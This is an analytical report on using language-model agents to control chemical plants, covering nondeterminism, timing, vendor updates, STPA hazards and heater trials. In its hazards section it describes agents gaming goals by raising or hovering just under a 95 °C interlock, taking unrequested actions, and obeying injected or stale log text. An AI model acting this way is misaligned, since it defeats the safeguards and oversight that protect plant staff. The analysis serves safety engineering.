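The temperature falls into one of four bands and the stirrer either turns or does not, which makes eight cases. An engineer can try them all in an afternoon. Each extra yes-or-no input doubles the number, and 20 yes-or-no inputs alone give about a million cases. Model-checking software can handle many programs of that size. It explores every state the program can reach, and either proves a rule such as "the feed valve never opens while the stirrer is stopped" or produces a sequence of inputs that breaks it. Model checking is harder for large programs that handle many numerical values, and many plants rely on the table and ordinary tests.

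Plants control changes through a procedure called management of change. An engineer who wants to raise the 95 °C limit to 97 °C writes a request, colleagues review the effect on hazards, and someone with authority signs it. Staff sometimes bypass the procedure, but anyone can still find the change by comparing the running program with the archived copy.

### Why one prompt can give many answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible token a score, and a sampling routine turns the scores into probabilities and draws one:

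probability of token *i* = e^(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σ e^(*zⱼ*/*T*)

Here *z* is the score and *T* is a setting called temperature, which is unrelated to heat. Suppose an agent has written "the feed should be" and the only plausible next tokens are "cut", with a score of 2, and "held", with a score of 1. The routine picks "cut" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At zero, it always picks the token with the highest score. CISA notes that developers usually build this randomness in on purpose.

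The makers of some leading models no longer let customers set the temperature to zero, which would be the obvious remedy. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, accepts no custom temperature. It also does not report token probabilities, so a customer cannot see how close the probabilities of "cut" and "held" were. Anthropic likewise rejects any request to Claude Opus 5 with a non-default temperature. Some services offer a seed, a number meant to fix the random draws, but OpenAI promises only a best effort at repeatable output. Microsoft warns that some variation remains common even when the seed and the server configuration match.

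Setting the temperature to zero would not be enough to make a model's output deterministic. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test in which the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

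The cause is rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,230 + 4 + 4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones. A PLC rounds too, but it adds in the same order every cycle.

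A language-model server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how it splits up long sums. The order of addition therefore depends on how busy the server is. This usually changes the tokens' scores too little to matter, but it can reverse the ranking of two tokens that are almost tied. *DiFR* (2025) explains that a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts, and that other users' requests can also affect which parts it uses.

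A single changed token can alter the rest of an answer. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 prompts one at a time and then again under mixed traffic. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most diverged again almost immediately. Much of this variation is probably harmless rewording, but some affects whether answers are correct. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* reports that the accuracy of five hosted models configured to be deterministic varied by up to 15% over ten runs on eight tasks.

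Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the arithmetic so that numbers are always added in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 Feynman texts then came out identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, adopted the method the same month.

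The fix was incomplete. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and its rival vLLM by comparing the raw scores bit by bit. Three of four configurations passed every test with one small model, but all four failed some tests of every kind with another. In one configuration, processing the prompt in pieces of a different size changed the scores in all 90 comparisons, though a changed score does not always change the text. Qin and colleagues then built their own server, with a machine-checked proof of repeatability, and it matched in all 5,488 comparisons. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches so that they always have the same shape.

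Repeatability therefore looks achievable, but it can slow the system down. In tests by Gond and colleagues on a shared server, one request that needed repeatable output cut the speed for everyone by more than half. They suggest this may be why companies mostly keep such modes for debugging. The drawback might be smaller for a plant that runs an open model on its own computer and handles one request at a time, since there are no other users to slow down. The plant would still need to keep constant how the server divides and reuses prompts.

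### When the answer arrives

Qin and colleagues' definition of determinism does not require a request to ever finish. An agent that takes 5 seconds to produce a plan once and 80 seconds to produce the same plan another time still satisfies the definition.

For each call to the model, the delay is roughly:

delay = network time + waiting at the server + (tokens written ÷ tokens per second) + time spent in tools

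The number of tokens is hard to predict because recent models reason for longer on some problems than on others, and Anthropic switched this behaviour on by default in Claude Opus 5. At 100 tokens per second, 300 tokens take 3 seconds and 6,000 take a minute. A model will probably reason for longer about an unfamiliar fault, which in a process like the unstable vessel of the previous section may also leave the least time to respond. A developer can limit the writing time by capping the number of tokens, but a model that reaches the cap stops mid-answer, possibly before it has issued a command.

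A hosted service adds delays that the plant cannot control. OpenAI returns an error when its servers are overloaded, sometimes with a minimum wait before retrying. It also monitors agents built on GPT-6 Astra for signs of misalignment, and can stop a conversation for review. These checks are sensible, but one that stopped an agent halfway through moving a reactor to new conditions would leave the move unfinished. OpenAI also sells a faster mode for some models, which can shorten the average delay but does not provide a proven maximum.

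Some methods that make the text repeatable make its timing less repeatable. In the method Gond and colleagues describe, the server generates tokens quickly, checks them in blocks and regenerates any that would differ between runs. More than half of requests need no regeneration, but a few need several rounds and take longer.

Engineers can set a deadline for the agent's commands. If no new command arrives within 20 seconds, for example, the PID controller keeps working towards the last accepted setpoint. CISA recommends this kind of fallback to conventional automation. It guarantees a response in time, but from the PID controller rather than the agent, and it helps only where holding the old setpoint is safe.

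### Repeatable but still unpredictable

Suppose a company solves all of these problems. Its agent runs on a fixed model in the plant, always answers in time, and gives exactly the same plan for exactly the same prompt. The engineers test it with the vessel at 84.0 °C and a low flow of cooling water, and it switches to the spare pump. They repeat the test 1,000 times with the same result. The repeats give them no more evidence than the first test did about what the agent will do at 84.1 °C.

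Engineers can calculate how the PID controller will respond to a small temperature change without testing it. Its proportional constant is 5 percentage points per degree, so an extra tenth of a degree opens the valve by another half a percentage point, plus a little from the other two terms. An interlock switches abruptly from one action to another at 95 °C, but an engineer chose that threshold. A language model's output can change abruptly wherever two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, and nobody chose those points or has a list of them.

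In the Feynman experiment, rounding errors in the last digits were enough to produce 80 different texts. A changed digit in a temperature reading, or a log entry that reads "strainer cleaned" where the tested one read "strainer blocked, cleaned", normally disturbs the calculation far more than rounding does. Repeatable arithmetic removes the rounding differences but not the near-ties between possible next words, so a small change in the input can still change the output.

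More testing can narrow the gap but can't close it. A log entry of 20 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10^100 possible versions. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far more sensible ones than anyone could test, whereas the interlocks have only eight cases. Repeatability can also make behaviour harder to find in testing. In the Feynman example, 0.8% of runs took the rarer branch at his birthplace, and 50 runs would miss a branch that rare about two-thirds of the time (0.992^50 ≈ 0.67). With a repeatable model, testers would see only one branch however many times they ran the prompt, and a slightly different prompt in the plant might lead to the other.

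Repeatability is still worth the effort. After an incident, engineers can replay the prompt, get the same bad plan, change one line and see whether the plan changes. Without repeatability, they may never reproduce the fault. But it does not limit the agent's behaviour on inputs they have not tried, and it does not make the output right. Qin and colleagues point out that a system can meet their definition and still produce the wrong result every time.

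Memory makes an agent's inputs even harder to specify. Many agents keep notes from one run to the next. A PLC also keeps values between cycles, but engineers named each value and know its range, whereas an agent's notes are free text that depends on everything that has happened since installation. Six months after passing its tests with an empty memory, an agent will be working from a prompt that nobody has tested. When the history grows too long, the software around the agent condenses it. OpenAI does this for customers in the Agents API it released in September 2026. If the condensed version omits that the spare pump also serves a second reactor, the agent may switch pumps without that warning in its prompt.

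### Changes that nobody at the plant decided on

When a company uses a model hosted by a vendor, the vendor decides when to update it. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how both models processed images, announced the fix and advised customers to rerun their evaluations. An agent that read screenshots of an operator's trend display might have behaved differently from that day on, even though the model's name was the same and nobody at the plant had approved a change. OpenAI also offers a name, "chat-latest", that always points to the newest ChatGPT model. It replaced the model behind that name in June, August and October 2026, and recommends other models for production use.

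Model providers also make smaller, less visible changes. OpenAI may alter the numerical settings of its servers a few times a year, and customers can detect this by monitoring a code it provides. Cohere warns that after it updates its models, a seed that used to give repeatable answers may stop doing so.

A customer can often choose a fixed version of a model, but providers eventually withdraw old versions. In August 2026 OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would withdraw four speech models, while control equipment commonly stays in service for well over a decade. The replacement may behave differently even where it is better. Anthropic tells customers moving to Claude Opus 5 that the model writes longer answers than its predecessor and delegates work to other agents more readily. It also advises them to remove old instructions telling the model to check its work, because these now cause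 too much checking. Engineers would need to retune and retest a prompt they had tuned for an earlier model.

Running an open model on the plant's own servers avoids the provider's changes, but the agent also reads maintenance logs, procedures and descriptions of its tools. A technician who adds a note about a pump changes the input the agent plans from. Plants would not put each log entry through management of change, because that would halt maintenance. CISA adds that changes to the production process can make a model less accurate even when the model stays the same.

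### Operators and optimisers vary too

Wouter Beneke, in *The Myth of Non-Determinism*, argues that this matters much less than critics suppose. He is the marketing lead at XMPro, which sells agent software to industry. He writes that operators make different decisions on different days, and that plants already use optimisers and machine learning. He thinks agents could even make plants more predictable, since they don't get tired or skip steps when a shift is short-staffed.

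Agents can fairly be compared with human operators, but engineers already design plants around human unreliability. No one expects an operator to stop a turbine from overspeeding in one second, and interlocks exist partly because operators make mistakes. If an agent is about as variable as a person, that justifies giving it a person's job under a person's limits, not letting it replace a PLC. A hundred plants running the same model could also share the same weakness, whereas one shift of operators may notice what another missed. Companies have decades of records on how operators fail but nothing comparable yet for agents.

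The optimisers and neural networks already in plants mostly have more of the four properties than a language-model agent does. A trained neural network is a fixed formula with the same number of multiplications each time, so engineers can put an upper limit on how long it takes to run. If its only inputs are the vessel's temperature and how fast that temperature is changing, they can test 1,000 values of each, a million combinations, in minutes. With dozens of inputs, there are too many combinations to test this way, and the network also becomes hard to inspect. A model-predictive controller searches for its answer and could in principle search for too long, so engineers limit the number of steps and specify what happens when the limit is reached.

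| Controller | Repeatable? | Bounded timing? | Inspectable? | Controlled change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC program | Yes | Yes | Largely | Yes |
| Model-predictive controller | Yes | Yes, with a limit on the search | Partly | Yes |
| Small neural network, no longer learning | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Human operator | No | No | No | Partly, through training and procedures |
| Agent on a hosted language model | No | No | No | Only partly |
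| Agent on the plant's own language model | Achievable | Only with a deadline and a fallback | No | For the model, but hardly for logs and memory |

Beneke also lists PID loops among the things that vary, because the same setpoint change can produce different responses. He concedes, though, that "the algorithm is deterministic, but the plant isn't." Engineers tuning a PID loop know the controller exactly but are uncertain about the plant, whereas with an agent they would be uncertain about both.

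His main argument is that determinism matters only where actions are taken. The agent's reasoning may vary, he says, as long as every decision falls within an approved set and fixed rules check each action before it reaches the equipment. Such checks do provide protection, although how much they can catch is a separate question. But they do not make the agent's choice among the permitted actions predictable. In the previous section, an agent ordered a valve to 80%, then 20%, then 80% again, and a rule that checked each order separately could have passed all three.

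XMPro's product also differs from the agents discussed here. By the company's own figures, language models supply about 8% of its agents' intelligence and drive none of the operational decisions. Beneke himself says agents whose rules exist only in a prompt are unsuitable for industrial operations. His argument supports keeping language models out of operational decisions, and CISA similarly advises that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

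### MCAS

A deterministic controller can still kill people. The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) used fixed logic, with no machine learning, to push the aircraft's nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. It could move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees, and could act again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

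On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) traced the error to a miscalibration during an earlier repair. MCAS responded exactly as programmed and pushed the nose down. The pilots brought it back up, and this happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

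MCAS's logic was repeatable and fast, and Boeing's engineers could have examined every line of it. The trouble came partly from their assumptions about the rest of the system, including the pilots. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, found that Boeing had expected pilots to react to a false activation within four seconds. One of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

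An AI agent able to reason about both sensors might have detected that one of them was wrong, but nobody could have shown beforehand that it would do so on every flight. Boeing instead added a few more fixed rules. The revised MCAS compares the two sensors, stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep. Because the old logic was fixed, investigators could trace what it had done on both flights, and engineers could check how the new rules would have handled the same readings.

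## What new hazards appear when a controller makes its own plans?

On both fatal 737 MAX flights, MCAS gave a deadly command that would have been right in a different situation. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), set out in Nancy Leveson and John Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), is a method for finding such hazards before an accident. The analyst lists the commands a controller can give and works out when each would be dangerous, whether or not any part has broken. The method suits AI agents because their software can run perfectly and still send the wrong command.

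### Four ways a command can be unsafe

The handbook defines an unsafe control action as one that "in a particular context and worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard." The context matters because engineers would never include a command that was always dangerous. For example, applying an aircraft's automatic brakes is essential on landing but dangerous during a normal take-off.

Suppose a blocked strainer cut off the reactor vessel's cooling water, and the interlock closed the feed valves when the vessel reached 95 °C. A technician has since cleaned the strainer, and the vessel has cooled to 60 °C. An agent that directly controls the steam, cooling water, stirrer and feed now has to return the vessel to 80 °C and resume production.

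| Type of unsafe command | Example during the restart | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The agent does not open the cooling valve once the reaction is giving off heat | The temperature climbs past 80 °C |
| Given when unsafe | It opens the feed valves while the stirrer is stopped | The liquids settle in layers and react suddenly when stirring resumes |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | It starts the feed at 60 °C, before warming the vessel | Unreacted liquid builds up and later reacts all at once |
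| Held too long or stopped too soon | It leaves the steam on until the thermometer reads 80 °C | Heat still in the jacket carries the vessel past 80 °C |

Leveson and Thomas say these four types cover every case. The last type applies only to commands with a duration, such as a flow of steam. The plant already has an interlock that closes the feed valves if the stirrer stops, but an analyst would still list the second row because STPA assumes the worst case, in which a safeguard may not work.

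The handbook traces unsafe commands to four kinds of cause: the controller may break down, choose its commands badly, receive a bad command from another controller, or have a wrong process model (its internal picture of the plant). An agent that plans has many new ways of arriving at the four existing types of unsafe command, but it does not create a fifth type.

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to language models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) examines an agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and might leak its code. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) also covers the people overseeing a model, including an engineer who shuts it down too early or too late. Neither paper is about an industrial process. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) comes closer, with an example from warehouse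 robots. It also notes that STPA identifies routes to an accident but doesn't estimate how much risk remains.

Agents are also harder to analyze because an analyst can list the tools an agent has, but not all the circumstances in which it might use them.

### When the agent's picture of the plant is wrong

**A plan for a state that has passed.** A language model plans from the readings in its prompt, and the plant keeps changing while it writes. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, note that its answer then stays in force until the next successful call. The oldest reading that the plant may be running on is therefore:

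maximum age of reading = response time + time until the next answer

If the agent takes 40 seconds to respond and delivers a new answer every 60 seconds, the answer controlling the vessel can be based on a reading up to 100 seconds old. If one call fails, the reading can be up to 160 seconds old. In the small unstable vessel described earlier, a 1-degree deviation would grow more than fivefold in 100 seconds.

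During the restart, the agent might read 78 °C and plan one more minute of steam. By the time it sends the command, the vessel is at 82 °C and the reaction is heating it further. A PID loop would act on a measurement less than a second old. Vyas and Mercangöz saw this problem in a process-control trial with real laboratory heaters, which kept running on the previous command while the model computed the next one. The readings then stopped matching its predictions, which led to more rounds of correction and further delay.

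A language model can produce a plausible calculation that gets the physics wrong by omitting something important. One calculation in the same trial ignored heat losses. Leaving out the heat of reaction in a calculation for the reactor would be worse.

Suppose the vessel still holds a normal charge of unreacted liquid, and the steam supplies a steady 100 kW. Counting only the steam, the agent calculates that warming the vessel from 60 to 80 °C will take 20 minutes. But the reaction adds about 25 kW at 60 °C and 100 kW at 80 °C, so the vessel reaches 80 °C in about 13 minutes. If the agent still runs the steam for the planned 20 minutes and leaves the cooling off, the vessel passes 95 °C before the steam stops. The interlock then signals the feed valves to close, but they are already shut. The next automatic defence is the safety system's emergency cooling at 105 °C.

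An agent would probably catch the error if it checked the thermometer every minute, but would miss it if it scheduled the steam and moved on to another task. A PID loop would reduce the steam as the vessel approached 80 °C, wherever the heat came from, because it responds to the measured temperature rather than a forecast. A model-predictive controller does use forecasts, and its model can be wrong, but it uses the same equations every time, so engineers can compare its predictions with plant records.

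The handbook warns about controllers that assume their earlier commands worked. Suppose the agent starts the spare cooling pump and the software returns "command accepted", but the pump's circuit breaker has tripped. The agent records that cooling is restored and turns on the steam. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agents in general, describes how a bad outcome can become evidence for later steps. A well-designed PLC program would wait for a signal from a flow switch and raise an alarm if none came. An engineer could require the same check of the agent, but would have to do so for every command where it matters.

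**An agent can lose track of the operating mode.** Suppose operators interrupt the restart overnight and fill the vessel with cleaning solution. In the morning, the agent resumes its saved plan and opens the feed valves. A PLC stores the operating mode as a named value, and its program can keep those valves closed in cleaning mode. An agent may have only a line about the mode in its notes, or no record of the change.

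In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) tested whether language models could judge the same command in two different plant states. For example, "Switch the heater on" was acceptable with a tank at 40 °C but unacceptable at 92 °C. They gave 15 such pairs to four fairly small open models. When the prompts left out the plant's state, the two prompts in each pair were identical, so no model could reliably tell the cases apart.

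When the state and the rules were added, the best model judged both cases correctly in 13 of the 15 pairs, and the others did so in 11, 4 and 0. Supplying the operating mode is therefore necessary but may not be enough. The test was small, used no equipment and provides little evidence about larger models.

It also shows that a simple accuracy score can be misleading. Given only the command, one model refused everything and scored 66%, while another allowed everything and scored 34%. Their scores differed only because 33 of the 50 test cases were unsafe.

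### When the plan itself is unsafe

An agent can diagnose a fault correctly and still respond badly. In *ADMITBench*, Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that correctly identifies a loss of cooling in a reactor but might then propose an action that breaks a procedure, relies on a suspect flow reading, exceeds the model's authority or comes too late. Their framework therefore scores the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. It also accepts "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as actions, although holding is safe only if the process can wait.

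**Steps that are safe individually can be unsafe together.** Suppose the cooling jacket can remove at most 140 kW of heat. Plant rules allow setpoints up to 84 °C and feed rates up to 10% above normal. To make up for lost production, the agent raises the setpoint to 84 °C, which increases the heat produced from 100 to about 132 kW. An hour later it raises the feed rate by 10%. The feed increase alone would have produced about 110 kW, but the two changes together produce about 145 kW, which is more than the jacket can remove.

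A PLC program would have made only the combinations of changes its engineers wrote. The rules were already flawed, because a human operator could have made both changes. The rules may have worked for years only because no operator ever did. An agent looking for extra production is more likely to try that combination.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, describe a household robot that puts water on to boil and then goes to collect a parcel. Neither action is dangerous at first, but the risk grows the longer the stove is unattended. A monitor that waits for a rule to be broken may act too late, so they developed one that estimates future risk. They tested it on household and driving tasks, so the claim that the same hazard applies to a reactor rests on argument rather than on these tests.

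An agent may add steps nobody asked for, which seem sensible from general knowledge but are wrong for the plant. During the restart, it might start the main cooling pump as well as the spare as a precaution. If the pipework is rated for one pump at a time, the extra pressure could burst a joint and cut off the cooling. A PLC can start a pump only at steps where its program calls for one.

In a process-control simulation that Vyas, Gill and colleagues describe in *From Detection to Action* (2026), the weaker of two models repeatedly switched on a pump that the recovery plan had not called for. The researchers suggest that weaker models add "common-sense" reasoning that conflicts with the plant's specification. The Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from four other countries warn in joint guidance that agents in general may bypass their instructions to achieve their objectives.

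**An agent may treat an interlock as an obstacle.** Suppose the agent's goal is to have the reactor back in production by six o'clock, and the 95 °C interlock keeps closing the feed valves. If the agent can edit the PLC program, raising the limit to 99 °C would bring it closer to the goal. Even without that access, it could hold the vessel at 94.5 °C, where the interlock never acts but almost no margin remains.

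This is a form of specification gaming, in which a system meets the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a computer's uptime, which might disable security updates because they require a restart. The example is hypothetical, and the evidence for such behaviour comes from agents in other work. A PID loop has no deadline to meet and cannot represent the interlock. It keeps adding up the error while the feed is shut and can overreact when the valves reopen, but engineers have known about that fault for decades and have standard corrections for it.

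An agent that makes its own plans may violate a constraint that nobody stated. Suppose the vessel has a glass lining that cracks if it warms faster than 2 °C a minute. The operators all know this, so nobody includes it in the agent's goal, which is only to restart as quickly as possible. The agent opens the steam valve fully, which warms the lining too fast and cracks it.

A fixed restart program may also lack the warming-rate limit, but it stays within that limit because its engineers chose a rate, watched the first few restarts and kept the settings that worked. An agent that devises a new restart each time loses that protection. Model-predictive controllers carry a similar risk because they often run a process right up to its stated limits, so a missing limit soon matters. For language-model agents in plants, this hazard is supported only by argument, though it is hard to see how an agent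 could reliably avoid breaking a limit it has never been given.

### When text becomes a command

A language model receives both its instructions and its information as text, and can mistake one for the other. A PLC, by contrast, reads numbered inputs, so nothing a technician types in a maintenance log can affect its outputs.

Suppose the agent searches the log during the restart and finds this entry: "Flow meter faulty. Ignore low-flow alarm and continue warm-up." A technician, not an attacker, wrote it two years ago. It was correct then, but the plant has since replaced the meter. The agent treats the entry as a current instruction and continues warming the vessel after the cooling flow drops.

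The log has become an unintended command path because the agent can act on what it reads there. In STPA, an analyst draws all the controllers and the commands that pass between them. If a plant uses an agent, the drawing should also include anyone whose writing the agent might read, such as maintenance contractors or the supplier who wrote the pump manual. Few of these people know that what they write could affect how the agent controls a reactor.

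An outsider can use the same path deliberately by planting an instruction in a document the agent is likely to read. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that tools can also send arbitrary instructions back to the model that called them. This evidence comes from agents used outside industrial control, mainly in office and software systems.

Filtering suspicious text would help only partly. Taukoor and colleagues distinguish detecting a claim of approval from establishing whether it is true. A filter can detect the claim in a ticket that reads "bypass approved by shift supervisor", but to find out whether the supervisor agreed, someone has to check a record that the ticket's writer could not have altered.

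### The same mistake in many places

Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one cause disables several things that were supposed to fail independently. Suppose an agent proposes a dangerous command, and each of two checks misses it 1 time in 100. If the checks are independent, both miss it 1 time in 10,000. A simple way to allow for shared causes is to assume that some fraction β of the misses affect both checks:

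chance that both miss ≈ β × *p* + ((1 − β) × *p*)²

Here *p* is the chance that one check misses the command. If a tenth of misses are shared, the chance that both checks miss it is about 1 in 900. If half are shared, it is about 1 in 200, so the second check only halves the risk.

If the agent that reviews plans runs on the same model as the agent that writes them, the two may have a large fraction of their failures in common (a high β). If the planner leaves out the heat of the reaction, the reviewer may make the same omission and approve the plan. Giving the reviewer a different prompt, or calling it a safety expert, does not necessarily prevent this. Using another company's model may help, but how much is uncertain because developers train their models on much of the same text.

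In trials by Vyas and colleagues, fixed checks on a simulation rejected bad proposals, but the weaker model sometimes kept making unacceptable ones after being told what was wrong, so asking the same model again was not an independent attempt. This is indirect evidence about reviewing agents, because the trials did not measure how often one would approve another agent's mistake.

Checks can also fail together because they share an input. If the planner, the reviewer and the human operator rely on the same flow meter and it reads too high, all three may conclude that cooling is adequate. The safety instrumented system has its own sensors for this reason.

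The same problem exists between plants. Suppose 100 factories, each drawing 20 megawatts, use agents built on one hosted model. The vendor updates the model, and the new version treats a common voltage warning as a reason to shut down. When a storm disturbs the grid, all 100 agents receive similar warnings and disconnect their factories at about the same time. The grid suddenly loses 2,000 megawatts of demand, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Each shutdown might have been safe for that factory. With different controllers, the factories would probably have disconnected at different times or not at all.

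If many plants use the same language model to make control decisions, one unfamiliar situation could expose the same weakness in all of them. Fixed-logic controllers can share faults too, and every 737 MAX carried the same flawed MCAS flight-control logic. But two chemical plants with identical programmable logic controllers share the built-in software, while each usually runs a program written for its own equipment. Plants that use the same language model also share whatever produces the decisions, so their operators can't treat a thousand plant-years without an accident as a thousand independent trials. Few plants run such agents, so this scenario rests on argument alone.

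### Faults that nobody foresaw

Fixed logic is weakest when something happens that its designers did not consider. It then typically fails in the first of the ways STPA lists, by not issuing a needed command. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* that a planner could help operators in these situations bring the plant to a safe state without a shutdown.

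A simulated reactor shows the possible benefit of an agent that makes its own plans. Deposits built up on the reactor's cooling surface, and the temperature controller kept opening the cooling valve until it was fully open, but the temperature continued to rise. The controller could do nothing more because it controlled only that valve. The agent reduced the feed, which lowered the heat from the reaction and stabilised the vessel at a lower rate of production.

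However, the researchers had programmed this fault into the simulation and given the agent a description of the plant's equipment and limits. An engineer who knew about the fault could have written a rule to cut the feed whenever the cooling valve is fully open and the temperature is still rising. The trial shows that an agent can find a sensible response without that rule, but not how it would handle a fault that nobody had considered.

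The researchers also acknowledge that a digital twin can test a recovery plan only against faults that someone has modelled. This makes the check least reliable for new faults, where the agent's flexibility is most valuable, because a plan may pass a simulation that leaves out whatever has gone wrong.

The benefit is most convincing when the fault is unusual but the physics of the response is well understood. Reducing the feed removes a source of heat whether the cause is a dirty surface, a blocked strainer or a failed pump, provided the reaction has not already run away. A plan to restart the feed under an unfamiliar fault would require a far more accurate understanding of the plant. There must also be enough time for the agent to plan and for something else to take over if the plan fails.

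The safety case for an agent also depends on what would happen without it. If an unforeseen fault would otherwise lead to a safe but expensive shutdown, the agent mainly saves money, and a bad plan could cause an accident instead. The case is stronger where shutting down is dangerous, or where the fixed logic would let the fault develop and no operator could respond in time. Even then, a company would need to show that the agent prevents more accidents than its plans cause, and unforeseen faults are too rare for a short trial to show this.

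## What has happened when learning systems and language-model agents ran real or simulated processes?

Nobody can yet count the accidents that agents have prevented, but researchers have published trials of language-model agents on small heaters, simulated chemical plants and a real air-handling plant. Companies have run a narrower kind of learning controller on working equipment for months or years. Both kinds have had real successes, but the success of one is weak evidence about the other.

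### Two heaters and a fan

In most designs, an agent adjusts targets and a PID loop controls the equipment. In the heater trial mentioned earlier, Vyas and Mercangöz let language models set the heating power directly.

The rig had two small electric heaters made for teaching, placed far enough apart that neither warmed the other. A fan blew on one of them throughout to imitate failing equipment. The agents had to hold the average of the two temperatures at a target. One agent received the readings and the heaters' physical properties, and proposed a power for each heater for the next 30 seconds. A second agent checked whether the proposal would bring the average closer to the target, and a third checked that each heater's power was between 0 and 0.3 watts. If a proposal failed a check, other agents revised it for a limited number of rounds. The researchers set the models' sampling temperature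 to zero.

On the real heaters, the agents took an average of 34.2 seconds per decision over 53 decisions, with a range of 10.6 to 72.7 seconds. Each setting was meant to last 30 seconds, so the average decision came after the current setting had expired. The variation is also a problem, because a delay that varies sevenfold is much harder to design for than a constant delay, which reduces the phase margin by a known amount.

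Vyas and Mercangöz then switched to a digital twin, partly because the room's temperature and the heaters' starting temperatures had made the hardware runs hard to repeat. They paused the simulated heaters while the model produced each decision, so the twin's results measure the quality of the decisions without the effect of delay. Decisions on the twin took 12.5 seconds on average, but the slowest took 93 seconds, which would have left real heaters without a new command for three planning periods.

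| Controller | Tested on | Average error (degrees) | Compared with PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | Real heaters | 0.76 | |
| GPT-3.5 | Real heaters | 1.03 | 1.4 times |
| PID | Digital twin | 0.21 | |
| GPT-3.5 | Digital twin | 0.62 | 2.9 times |
| GPT-4o | Digital twin | 0.82 | 3.9 times |
| GPT-4o-mini | Digital twin | 1.29 | 6.1 times |
| LLaMA-3.2 | Digital twin | 1.88 | 9.0 times |
| LLaMA-3 8B | Digital twin | 2.12 | 10.1 times |

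The paper's abstract claims "similar performance" to PID, which is defensible for the real heaters but too generous for the twin. On the real heaters, GPT-3.5's average error was about a third larger than PID's, and its error was only 11% larger on a second measure that gives more weight to large errors. But PID itself did more than three times worse there than on the twin, so conditions in the room may have hidden much of the difference between the controllers. On the twin, where conditions were the same for both controllers and the model had unlimited time to respond, the best language model had nearly three times PID's error. The paper's conclusion is more cautious. It recommends PID for loops where delay matters and presents language models mainly as supervisors or advisers.

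The two LLaMA models had the largest errors but went through the fewest revisions. LLaMA-3 8B's temperature proposals were revised twice, compared with 32 times for GPT-4o's. The checking agents also ran on language models, so the weaker models may have approved bad proposals that a better checker would have rejected. A low rejection count is therefore poor evidence that an agent is controlling the process well.

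The models were also bad at predicting what their own settings would do. In one example, a forecast was 0.09 degrees too high after 3 seconds and 3.31 degrees too high after 30. Between those two times, the correct equations gave a rise of about half a degree, while the language model predicted 3.7. One cause was that a model treated the whole 30 seconds as a single step. The calculation needs many small steps because heat losses change as the heater warms. Another cause was leaving out heat losses altogether, as described in the previous section.

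Developers can avoid this by not asking the language model to do the arithmetic. *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025) describes a GPT-4o controller for a heater and a fan that suggests several settings, runs each through a separate prediction model and chooses one based on the results. The accuracy of the forecasts then depends on the prediction model, though each decision takes more steps.

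The same Imperial College paper tested planning separately from physics. The researchers generated random maps of operating states, the largest with 25 states and 300 permitted moves between them, and asked models for a route from a faulty state to normal operation. GPT-4o's first answer was valid in 80 to 100% of cases, depending on the size of the map, and it found a valid route every time within five revisions. A small LLaMA model found valid routes in only 30% of cases on the two largest sizes, often proposing routes the checker had already rejected. An ordinary search algorithm solves such maps every time, in a fraction of a second. A language model would be useful where nobody has mapped the states, which this test did not cover.

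Two heaters that together produce less than a watt are also about as forgiving as a process can be, because they respond slowly, settle by themselves and can't hurt anyone. Du and Chan conclude from research of this kind that, as a general rule, a language model should act as a slow supervisor while a fast, proven controller keeps the process stable. They identify the widespread lack of formal stability proofs, even for this arrangement, as the field's central open problem.

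### Recovering from faults in simulated plants

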